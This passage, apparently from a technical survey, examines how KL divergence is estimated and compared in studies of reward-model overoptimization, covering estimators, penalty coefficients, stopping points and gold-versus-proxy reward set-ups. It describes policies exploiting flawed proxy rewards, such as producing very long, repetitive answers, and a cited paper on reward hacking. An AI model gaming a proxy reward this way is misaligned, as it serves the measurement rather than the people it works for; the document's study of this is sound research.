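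Tied rewards have the same effect as repeated responses. Suppose a program marks answers right or wrong and the reference policy is right 20% of the time. However large *n* is, best-of-*n* can do no better than return a random right answer, so the divergence can't exceed log(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats.

### Estimators for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no comparable formula, because how far the policy moves depends on the whole course of training. Researchers instead estimate the divergence from the log-ratios of sampled responses:

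$$\ell=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that many software libraries follow, compared three ways to turn log-ratios into an estimate. Each takes the average of one of these quantities over the sampled responses:

$$k_1=\ell,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12\ell^2,\qquad k_3=e^{-\ell}-1+\ell.$$

$k_1$ is unbiased because its average is the KL divergence by definition. But it is negative for any response that is less likely under the current policy than under the reference policy, and the positive and negative values partly cancel, which makes the estimate noisy. $k_2$ is never negative, and its average is close to the KL divergence when the two policies are close. $k_3$, which adds $e^{-\ell}-1$ to $k_1$, is also never negative. It is unbiased because $e^{-\ell}$ is the reference probability divided by the current one,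 which averages 1 under the current policy, so the added term averages zero.

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. With means 0.1 apart, the true divergence is 0.005 nats. The standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$, and $k_2$ had a bias of only 0.2%. With means 1 apart, the true divergence is 0.5 nats. The standard deviations of $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ were 2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the true value, and $k_2$ was 25% too high. On these results, $k_3$ is the best choice, but Schulman tested divergences only up to 0.5 nats, and reinforcement learning runs often go far beyond that.

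Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, tested larger divergences. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, then sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, $k_1$ averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while $k_3$ averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. $k_3$ was less reliable because $e^{-\ell}$ is very large for rare responses, often negative reviews, to which the original model assigned much higher probability than the fine-tuned one. Amini and colleagues attribute $k_3$'s low average to numerical instability in calculating this ratio, and note that its variance can be infinite for some prompts.

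Their own estimator uses a standard statistical technique called Rao–Blackwellization, which replaces a random quantity with its exact average wherever that average is available. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), although sampling uses only one of them. At each position *t* of a sampled response, the estimator computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, then adds up the results:

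$$\sum_t\sum_v \pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here *v* runs over the whole vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. The estimator is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of $k_1$. In the film-review test, it averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.11. It adds little computation compared with generating the responses.

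### Bias in the value and bias in the gradient

An estimator gives the KL divergence that a study plots, and it can also supply the penalty that training tries to keep low. The penalty affects training through its gradient, which is how fast the divergence changes as the weights change. An estimator can be right on average but have the wrong gradient, or the reverse.

In the earlier two-response example, the reference policy gives A half the time and the optimized policy gives it 90% of the time. The true divergence is 0.368 nats, and at this point it increases at 2.20 nats per unit of probability the optimized policy adds to A.

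| Estimator | Average value (true: 0.368) | Standard deviation of one sample | Gradient from differentiating the estimator (true: 2.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.368 | 0.66 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | 0.285 | 0.34 | 2.20 |
| $k_3$ | 0.368 | 0.67 | 4.44 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 0.368 | 0 | 2.20 |

Updating the policy changes both the log-ratio of each response and how often each response appears. Software that differentiates a KL estimate on already sampled responses captures only the change in the log-ratios. Tang and Munos (2025) warn in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that this usually gives the wrong gradient, and that several open-source releases do it. For $k_1$, the resulting gradient averages exactly zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect. For $k_3$, it is the gradient of a different quantity, the divergence from the reference policy to the optimized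 one. For $k_2$, the gradient is correct, even though $k_2$ is a biased estimate of the divergence.

The Rao–Blackwellized estimator is exact here because each response is a single token. In longer responses, the model's weights also affect which earlier tokens it samples, so Amini and colleagues derive a separate estimator for the gradient.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested how much this matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems, with $k_1$ or $k_3$ subtracted from the reward or differentiated as part of the loss. Of these four combinations, only $k_1$ in the reward gives the correct gradient. Putting $k_3$ in the reward made training collapse, partly or completely, at every penalty coefficient λ they tried. Putting $k_1$ in the loss often made training unstable. Putting $k_3$ in the loss, the usual choice with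 the GRPO algorithm, kept training stable but gave weaker models. With Qwen and λ = 0.05, $k_1$ in the reward scored 6% higher on maths tests and 19% higher on science tests, in relative terms.

Two studies can therefore use the same λ and penalize different quantities, even if both plot an unbiased estimate of the divergence. A study can also use one estimator in training and another for its plots. Amini and colleagues trained some policies with $k_1$ and others with their own estimator, then used their own to plot the divergence of both sets.

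### How 16 nats can read as 144

Coste and colleagues measured the KL divergence of their reinforcement learning policies with $k_2$, the average of half the squared log-ratio. They chose it because $k_1$ is noisy and can be negative. Most of their runs stayed below 150 by this measure, and they cut off the plots at that value.

Suppose they took each log-ratio over a whole response, and that the log-ratios follow a normal distribution with mean *K*, the true KL divergence. The variance then has to be 2*K*, because only that value makes $e^{-\ell}$ average 1. The average of a squared quantity is its variance plus its squared mean, so

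$$\mathbb{E}[k_2]=\tfrac12\left(2K+K^2\right)=K+\frac{K^2}{2}.$$

At *K* = 0.5, this gives 0.625, which matches the 25% bias in Schulman's test. At *K* = 16, it gives 144.

Even if the log-ratios are not normally distributed, $k_2$ computed over whole responses averages at least *K*²/2, where *K* is the true KL divergence. This is because the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average. If the true KL divergence were 16 nats, the average estimate would be at least 128.

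The result depends on whether the log-ratios cover whole responses or single tokens. Coste and colleagues' formula doesn't specify this, and neither does the documentation for their code, *llm_optimization*. The following table shows what each calculation would give for the same policy, with a true KL divergence of 16 nats and responses of 256 tokens (the longest that Coste and colleagues allowed). It assumes that every token contributes equally and independently, and that the log-ratios are normally distributed.

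| Calculation | Reading |
|---|---|
| $k_1$ over whole responses, or summed over tokens | 16 |
| $k_2$ over whole responses | 144 |
| $k_2$ for each token, summed | 16.5 |
| $k_2$ for each token, averaged | 0.064 |
| $k_3$ for each token, summed | 16 |
| $k_3$ over whole responses, in a sample of a few thousand | about 15 |

The last row is low although $k_3$ is unbiased. Half of the average of $e^{-\ell}$ comes from responses with log-ratios below −16, which turn up about once in 130 million draws. A sample of ordinary size contains none of them, so $e^{-\ell}$ averages close to 0 instead of 1. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, encountered the same exponential in training. Their models don't generate text from left to right, so they had to estimate the likelihoods of whole responses. On Sudoku puzzles, training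 stalled with $k_3$ and collapsed with $k_1$, but was stable with $k_2$.

Coste and colleagues' readings are too large to be per-token averages. An average of 150 per token would require a typical log-ratio of about 17, which means the probability of an ordinary token would have to change by a factor of more than 30 million. They must therefore have used whole responses or summed over tokens. Under the assumptions above, a reading of 150 corresponds to a true divergence of 16.3 nats if they used whole responses, and about 121 nats if they summed over 256 tokens. Their best-of-*n* runs ended at 8.4 nats by the formula, so their reinforcement learning plots extend about 2 or 14 times as far as those runs. Coste and colleagues caution in a caption that the best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning scales differ, partly because of how they calculated the divergence.

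The choice between these readings changes the shape of the curve but not the order of points along a run whose divergence keeps growing, so it can't create or remove a peak. Coste and colleagues drew their axis with a square-root scale, and at high divergence the square root of *K* + *K*²/2 is nearly proportional to *K*. If they used whole responses, the right-hand part of their axis is close to linear in the true divergence, and coefficients that another study fitted against the square root of KL divergence wouldn't carry over.

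### Tokens and response length

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the KL divergence between two policies is also a sum over tokens. Some researchers report this sum and others report the mean per token. If the sum is 16 nats and responses are 256 tokens long, the mean is 0.0625 nats per token.

KL divergence summed over tokens grows with response length. If a policy diverges from the reference policy by 0.05 nats per token, the total is 5 nats for 100-token responses and 15 nats for 300-token ones. Overoptimized policies often write longer answers. In the samples that Coste and colleagues published, policies trained with reinforcement learning against a single proxy gave very long, repetitive answers. Longer responses can therefore account for part of the increase in KL along the horizontal axis, and a per-token mean would hide this growth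 in length.

Length limits matter for the same reason. Shah and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 tokens in their main maths experiments and 4,096 in others. At the same divergence per token, a 4,096-token response has 16 times the total divergence of a 256-token response.

A mean per token can also be computed in two ways. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and another has 990, and each has a total log-ratio of 5 nats. Averaging within each response, then across the two responses, gives about 0.25 nats per token. Dividing the total log-ratio by the total number of tokens gives 0.01.

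Averaging KL divergence over prompts also hides how much it varies between them. The best-of-*n* formula gives the same value for every prompt, but a policy trained with reinforcement learning can average 5 nats by diverging from the reference policy by 50 nats on one prompt in ten and not at all on the others.

### Direction

Gao and colleagues plot $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\parallel\pi_{\text{ref}})$, often called reverse KL. Most training penalties use the same direction, as in the RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. Forward KL swaps the two policies and averages over the reference policy's responses.

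Swapping the direction of the KL divergence changes the two-response example only from 0.368 nats to 0.511, but it changes best-of-*n* far more. By the same percentile argument, the forward divergence is *n* − 1 − log *n*, which is 12.2 nats at *n* = 16 and 992 at *n* = 1,000, compared with 1.84 and 5.91 in the usual direction. The forward divergence is so large at *n* = 1,000 because best-of-1,000 almost never returns most of the responses the reference policy gives.

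### Temperature, top-p and old samples

Sampling settings change a model's output without changing its weights. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. At each step, top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough to cover a share *p* of the probability.

The estimators assume that the responses were sampled from the distribution whose probabilities go into the log-ratio. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, if the tokens come from any other source, $k_3$ is still non-negative but no longer estimates KL divergence in either direction.

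Suppose the policy that gives A 90% of the time samples with top-p set to 0.9. Response A alone covers 90% of the probability, so the policy always outputs A, and its true divergence from the untruncated reference policy is 0.69 nats. If the researchers calculate log-ratios from the policy's probabilities before truncation, $k_1$ gives 0.59 and $k_3$ gives 0.14. Without top-p, the policy's divergence is still 0.37.

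Systems that generate responses and update the policy in parallel have a similar problem, because the responses come from a slightly older version of the policy. Amini and colleagues correct for this by weighting each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when it was sampled.

Top-p also affects which policy a best-of-*n* curve measures KL divergence from. Coste and colleagues generated responses with top-p at 0.9 but set it to 1.0 for reinforcement learning, so their best-of-*n* formula measures divergence from a truncated version of the reference policy. Truncating at 0.9 can add up to 0.105 nats per token relative to the full model. Over 100 tokens, that could come to 10.5 nats, more than the 8.4 the formula gives for their largest *n*.

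### A reference policy that changes

The two studies measure KL divergence from different reference models, so zero nats corresponds to a different model in each. Gao and colleagues used their fine-tuned GPT-3 model as the reference, and Aouad and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions.

The reference policy can also change within a study. Some developers train in rounds and replace the reference policy with the latest model at the start of each round, which resets the divergence to zero. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with a KL penalty and training without one.

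KL divergences from successive rounds of optimization don't add up to the distance from the original model. Suppose a team applies best-of-16, trains a new policy to reproduce the selected responses exactly, and then applies best-of-16 to that policy with the same proxy. If responses never repeat, each round moves the policy 1.84 nats from that round's reference policy, for a total of 3.67. But picking the best of 16 responses that were each the best of 16 is equivalent to picking the best of 256, so the final policy is 4.55 nats from the original. A plot that resets the reference policy each round would show the final policy at 1.84.

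In other cases, the sum of the per-round divergences is too high. If a second round undoes the first, the policy ends up at zero nats from the original, even though the divergence was positive in both rounds.

Gao and colleagues point out that PPO implicitly penalizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\parallel\pi)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a recent version of the policy rather than the initial one. This divergence runs in the opposite direction to the one they plot. It measures how much the policy has changed recently, so it can stay small throughout a run that ends hundreds of nats from the initial policy.

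## KL penalties, targets and stopping points

An overoptimization curve ends where the researchers stopped optimizing. For best-of-*n*, they choose the largest *n*. For reinforcement learning, they can fix the penalty coefficient λ, adjust it during training to reach a chosen KL divergence, or stop after a set number of steps. The same setting can produce very different amounts of optimization in two studies.

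### Fixed coefficients and KL targets

A fixed λ doesn't fix how far the policy moves. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same λ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust λ during training:

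$$e_t=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_t-D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

Here $D_t$ is the current KL divergence. With a target of 10 nats, λ rises by 1% per update when the policy is at 11 nats and by 2% when it is at 12 nats. Clipping caps the increase at 2%, even at 100 nats. Doubling λ therefore takes at least 35 updates, so a policy that moves quickly can overshoot the target for a while.

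Ziegler and colleagues set a KL target of 6 nats for a model that wrote vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for one that wrote cheerful text. For summaries, they fixed the KL penalty coefficient instead, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

With a KL controller, a falling reward isn't necessarily a sign of overoptimization. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run whose controller started at λ = 0.05. The reward began to drop partway through because the policy had moved so far from the initial model that the penalty outweighed the reward, and training pulled the policy back toward that model. Since the proxy reward itself fell, plotting both the proxy and gold rewards would distinguish this from overoptimization.

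In *Lecture 10*, Lambert describes a later shift back to small fixed coefficients, and to no penalty at all in many recipes that reward a model for verifiably correct answers. The developers of GLM-5 dropped the penalty to speed up learning, and Moonshot AI's recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set λ to zero. Researchers would have to choose a reference policy before they could plot KL divergence for a run that lacks one.

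### Why λ depends on the reward scale

Suppose training succeeds completely and finds the policy with the highest average proxy reward minus λ times the KL divergence. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximize is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\parallel\pi^*),$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

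*Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities in π\* add up to 1. It doesn't depend on π, so the best policy is π\* itself, where the divergence from π\* is zero. The optimum is therefore the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and then rescaled.

The reward and λ appear only as the ratio *r*/λ, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, and their rewards are 1 and 0. At λ = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the better one 88% of the time. Doubling the rewards to 2 and 0 raises this to 98%, and then raising λ to 1 brings it back to 88%. A reward model's zero and unit are both arbitrary, but only the unit affects the optimal policy, because *Z* absorbs any constant added to every reward.

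If the proxy reward under the reference policy follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, multiplying by $e^{r/\lambda}$ gives another normal distribution with the same spread and a mean higher by σ²/λ. The KL divergence between two such distributions is the squared difference in means divided by 2σ²:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\parallel\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{(\sigma^2/\lambda)^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda^2}.$$

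With a KL penalty coefficient of λ = 0.5, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 2 nats if the standard deviation of the reward model's scores, σ, is 1, and 8 nats if σ is 2. Two teams using the same λ and otherwise equivalent reward models could therefore end up with policies that differ fourfold in KL divergence from the reference, because one reward model's scores are twice as spread out.

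The formula also predicts that halving λ quadruples the divergence. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization work, reducing λ from 0.10 to 0.05 raised it fivefold, from 3.8 to 19 nats, but this compares only two runs. The formula can't hold for very small coefficients. With σ = 1 and λ = 0.01, it gives 5,000 nats and an average reward 100 standard deviations above the starting point. No real reward model's scores follow a normal distribution that far out. Researchers usually stop runs with such a weak penalty well before they reach the optimum. Even in an artificial task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues' policies were clearly below the optimum after 2 million training episodes, though longer training closed most of the gap.

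Published values of λ are hard to compare because the strength of the penalty depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the reward to a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, so their λ values of 0.1 and 0.03 have a definite unit. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, used 0.05 and divided rewards by a running standard deviation, so the unit could change during a run. Ouyang and colleagues got the best human ratings for InstructGPT with λ between 0.01 and 0.02, which is not necessarily a weaker penalty than Ziegler and colleagues used. If the InstructGPT reward had a standard deviation of 0.2, a λ of 0.02 would be equivalent to 0.1 on Ziegler and colleagues' scale.

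The spread of rewards can also vary between prompts. When a program marks answers right or wrong, a policy that solves a problem with probability *p* has a reward variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 10%. When λ is large, the optimal divergence is roughly the variance divided by 2λ², so it is nearly three times as large for the problem solved half the time. When GRPO divides rewards by each group's standard deviation, this estimate becomes 1/(2λ²) for every problem the policy sometimes solves, as Liu and colleagues show in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*. Turning this normalization on or off therefore changes the effective strength of a given λ by a factor that depends on how often the policy solves the problem.

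Comparisons within one study can have the same flaw. Coste and colleagues compare single proxies with ensembles at equal values of λ. Suppose five proxies each have a standard deviation of 1 and any two have a correlation of 0.5. Their average has a variance of 0.6, so at λ = 0.5 its optimum is 1.2 nats from the reference policy, compared with 2 for a single proxy. The ensemble would overoptimize less partly because its effective penalty was stronger. This matters most at larger λ, where the penalty limits how far the policy moves, and hardly matters when the run reaches its step limit first.

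A KL target does not depend on the reward's units. If every reward doubles, the controller doubles λ and the policy ends at about the same divergence. What a given target means still depends on the KL estimator and the reference policy.

### Where the search stops

Coste and colleagues report no overoptimization in best-of-*n* with their two conservative ensemble methods, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization. Their result covers *n* up to 12,500, or a KL divergence of 8.4 nats by the usual formula. Gao and colleagues went to *n* = 60,000, or 10 nats. If a gold curve peaked at 9 nats, reaching the peak would take about 22,000 responses per prompt, which is beyond the range Coste and colleagues covered.

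Coste and colleagues stopped at 12,500 responses per prompt because generating and scoring that many for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 processors. At that rate, 60,000 responses per prompt would take about 3,400 hours, and each further nat of KL divergence would multiply the time by 2.7.

Coste and colleagues also found it hard to observe overoptimization of a single proxy with clean labels in the range of *n* they could test, so they used noisy labels to bring it out when they reproduced the 2022 curves. If the gold score doesn't decline for an ensemble trained on clean labels, that is therefore weak evidence that the ensemble prevented a decline. The noisy-label results are more informative, because the gold score did decline for single proxies within the same range.

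Reinforcement learning runs are usually limited by a number of steps, which is even less comparable. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run twice as long reaches about four times the divergence. How much the policy changes per step also varies. Coste and colleagues trained for 3,000 PPO steps in most experiments but doubled this for their 1.3-billion-parameter proxies because the policy was changing more slowly. The advantage of ensembles over those larger proxies was clearer after the extra steps. If they had used 3,000 steps for every proxy, they would have compared small and large proxies at different stages of optimization.

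Coste and colleagues also ran one set of experiments for 10,000 steps, with λ = 0.01. They found that the ensembles' gold scores stayed high, and suggested that performance would stay close to optimal however far the optimization went. But more steps under a penalty don't always mean more optimization. In Gao and colleagues' runs with stronger penalties, the KL divergence levelled off, after which further training mostly keeps the policy where it is. How strongly the longer run tests the suggestion depends on how much farther the policy moved from the reference policy after step 3,000.

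Learning rate matters as much as the step count. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarize Reddit posts for about one pass through the data. In place of the KL penalty, they used a bonus for entropy (the randomness of the policy's output). At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized with every bonus they tried. At a tenth of that rate, it trained stably and beat its starting point, even with the bonus set to zero. The lower rate may have prevented overoptimization or only postponed it past the end of the run.

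Stopping late can also mislead. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It tested seven values of the penalty weight λ. With many of the weaker penalties, the models performed best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. A study that evaluated only the final models would have reported poor results for settings that had produced good models earlier.

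Rafailov and colleagues treated the seven values of λ as KL budgets, but the same λ led to different KL divergences. Their 1-billion-parameter model diverged much more than the larger ones. Models trained with IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss function, generally diverged less than those trained with the other methods.

### Equal KL is not equal optimization

Two policies can be equally far from the reference policy even though one has optimized the proxy much more than the other. Suppose the reference policy opens its responses with one of 1,000 equally likely phrases, and the choice of phrase affects neither the proxy score nor the gold score. A policy that differs only in always using the same phrase has moved 6.9 nats without raising either score. Best-of-1,000 sampling moves 5.9 nats by the formula and, if the proxy reward is normally distributed, raises it by 3.24 standard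 deviations.

If proxy reward is normally distributed under the initial policy, with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient λ gains σ²/λ in reward and moves σ²/(2λ²) nats from the initial policy. The largest possible gain for *K* nats is therefore $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. Best-of-1,000 uses about 5.9 nats and gains 3.24 standard deviations, which is 94% of the maximum of 3.44. If a policy trained with reinforcement learning made the same gain but ended at 60 nats, it could have done so with 5.25, and the other 55 nats came from changes that didn't increase proxy reward.

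Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize it. They explain that best-of-*n* searches close to the initial policy, while each reinforcement learning step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. At 8 nats in their main figure, the best-of-*n* policy is far along its curve, while the reinforcement learning policy is near the start of its own.

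Reinforcement learning just looks slower than best-of-*n* when gold reward is plotted against KL, but the two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted it against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning initially needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-*n*, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" advised against comparing algorithms by KL divergence, because some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially and raise KL only slightly. The paper considered KL a good measure within a single method, partly because its policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same divergence.

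Çağatan and Akgün's results suggest that this regularity doesn't always hold. In their entropy-bonus runs, the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away from the reference policy without collapsing immediately. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at similar KL divergences and did worse than its starting point with all six bonus sizes, even though Çağatan and Akgün used lower learning rates for it. They conclude that how much KL a model can tolerate depends on the model.

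The trouble at the middle size is hard to explain by scale alone, and Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration with only one random seed, so some of the difference could be chance. A KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus rewards the policy for making its own responses less probable, which can push it farther away. Gao and colleagues used neither in their 2022 comparison of policy sizes, so the newer result doesn't directly contradict theirs. The newer experiment does rule out a universal safe number of nats that someone could take from one study and apply to another model and training objective.

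The direction in which a policy moves matters because a proxy is more reliable on some responses than on others. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, modelled which tokens appear in the proxy's training responses. They split the responses generated during reinforcement learning by whether they contained any token outside that model's range, and compared each with a response from the initial policy. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs made up of responses within the range and 58.1% of pairs made up of responses outside it. The share of responses outside the range grew as training went on. KL divergence from the reference policy doesn't distinguish a move towards responses the proxy scores more reliably from an equally large move towards responses it scores less reliably.

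### Do KL penalties reduce overoptimization?

Two studies appear to conflict on whether a KL penalty reduces overoptimization. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several penalty coefficients. At a given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same whatever the coefficient. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, which they called "akin to early stopping". Coste and colleagues, using single proxies trained on noisy labels, found that a penalty coefficient of λ = 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but significantly reduced performance.

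The first finding is about the frontier, the gold reward that a policy can reach at each KL divergence, while the second is about the endpoint, where a run finishes. In the invented example below, three runs follow the same gold curve, which rises to 1.0 at a KL divergence of 20 nats and then declines.

| λ | KL divergence at the end | Gold gain at the end | Decline during the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
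| 0 | 60 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.0 | No |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.6 | No |

As in Coste and colleagues' experiment, the strongest penalty eliminates overoptimization, but the run ends at 0.6, which is 0.4 below the best available result. Stopping the first run at 5 nats would have given the same score, so the penalty has no effect on the frontier, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Ouyang and colleagues' human ratings are also consistent with this, since both λ = 0 and λ = 2 gave poor results and the best values lay in between.

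So the two findings are compatible. To contradict Gao and colleagues, a penalized policy would have to earn a higher gold reward than an unpenalized one at the same KL divergence, and Coste and colleagues don't claim that. They compare final scores and whether each curve declines. They also found that λ = 0.01 was enough to prevent a decline when combined with a conservative ensemble, but the ensemble is a different proxy reward and so produces a different gold curve. A better proxy can delay the decline, and a weak penalty can then end the run before the decline starts.

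Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* disagrees with the 2022 result from Gao and colleagues. The textbook says that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though training may take more steps to get there. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL distance, penalized policies had higher proxy reward but no measurable improvement in gold reward, so the gap between the two was larger. A plausible reason is that the penalty discourages changes that increase KL distance without raising proxy reward, so a penalized policy has optimized the proxy more by the time it reaches the same distance.

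*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a KL penalty to help little. With a suitable penalty weight λ, maximizing the proxy with a KL penalty is equivalent to maximizing it within a fixed KL limit. A tighter limit leaves fewer policies to choose from, but the choice among them still depends on the flawed proxy.

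The empirical case is less settled. Gao and colleagues tested the frontier with one policy size and one proxy size, and warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Checking it in other settings would require gold scores throughout runs with different coefficients, and several seeds for each coefficient. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) takes a related approach to compare a new algorithm with PPO, varying λ and plotting only the final policies. However, it plots the reward model's score, so the comparison shows how much proxy reward each algorithm achieves for a given KL, but not what happens to the gold reward.

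Papers on newer methods also often compare final results with those of the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) argues that policies often exploit narrow peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change in the response causes a large change in score. The researchers penalize the size of the training gradient, which steers the policy towards flatter regions, and report higher win rates than with a KL penalty. A higher final win rate could come from a better gold curve or from stopping closer to the peak of the same curve. Telling these apart would require comparing the methods at matched KL divergences within one training algorithm.

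## What stands in for the truth

Whether and where a gold curve falls depends on the gold measure. In most overoptimization studies, this measure is a reward model that labels the comparisons used to train the proxy and later scores the optimized policy. The peak can move depending on the gold model's size relative to the proxy's, the errors the two models share, and how the researchers turn the gold model's scores into labels.

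### Six set-ups compared

| Study | Gold measure | Proxy | Policy | Comparisons | Label noise | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B reward model | 3M to 3B | GPT-3, 1.2B or 6B | 100,000 | None | InstructGPT |
| Coste and colleagues | 7B AlpacaFarm reward model | 7M, 44M, 1.3B | Pythia 1.4B | 46,000 | None, or 25% or 35% of labels flipped | AlpacaFarm |
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-4 win rate against the dataset's summaries | No separate model | Pythia 1B, 2.8B, 6.9B | One pass through the Reddit summary comparisons | Natural disagreement among human labellers | Reddit posts |
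| Dai and colleagues | Llama3-8B reward model | GPT-2-large 774M, TinyLlama 1.1B, ShearedLlama 2.7B | Alpaca-7B | 30,000 | None, or 15% in one test | UltraFeedback |
| Wolf and colleagues | 7B AlpacaFarm reward model | 70M, 160M | Pythia 410M | 1,000 per round, four rounds | None added | AlpacaFarm |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70B Nemotron reward model | Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 600 to 300,000 | None, or labels sampled from the gold scores | Arena (questions from users of a chatbot comparison site) |

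Some of these columns are less comparable than they look. Coste and colleagues list a proxy built from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model as 44M, because they counted parameters after removing the layer that turns the model's internal state into words. Wolf and colleagues started from the same checkpoint, which Coste and colleagues had released, but list it as 70M.

Studies also differ in how many comparisons they make per prompt. Coste and colleagues' 46,000 comparisons come from 46,000 prompts, with one pair each. Aouad and colleagues made 300 pairs for every prompt, so their largest dataset covers 1,000 prompts and their smallest covers two. Because they enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, they can't separate the benefit of more labels from that of more varied prompts.

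A more basic difference is that, in the study by Rafailov and colleagues, people chose the preferred summaries in the training data but GPT-4 judged the results. In the other five studies, the same gold model labels the data and judges the results, so optimizing a proxy that matched it perfectly would never cause overoptimization. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiment, a policy that had learned people's choices perfectly could still lose win rate wherever GPT-4 disagrees with those people. A falling win rate in that study could reflect errors in learning the labels, disagreement between the labellers and GPT-4, or both.

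### Proxy capacity and coverage

Researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxy. Coste and colleagues explain that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, and the difference in size imitates that shortfall. The gold model had 2 to 2,000 times as many parameters as the proxy in Gao and colleagues' experiments, 5 to 1,000 times as many in Coste and colleagues', 18 to 117 times in Aouad and colleagues' and only 3 to 10 times in Dai and colleagues'. The gold score generally peaks earlier when the gap is wider.

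These ratios are only a rough guide to capacity. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on far more text than EleutherAI used for Pythia, so a Qwen3 proxy with 0.6 billion parameters may approximate its gold model better than a Pythia proxy with 1.3 billion does.

A larger proxy also can't make up for missing data. Suppose a gold model's scores rise with length up to 200 words and then fall. If the proxy's training responses run from 50 to 400 words, the labels include cases where a longer answer loses, and a larger proxy is more likely to learn where scores start to fall. If the responses run from 50 to 150 words, the longer answer always wins, so a proxy of any size could give ever higher scores to longer answers. Gao and colleagues use a similar example to explain why their gold curves fall. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers in other experiments with InstructGPT prompts.

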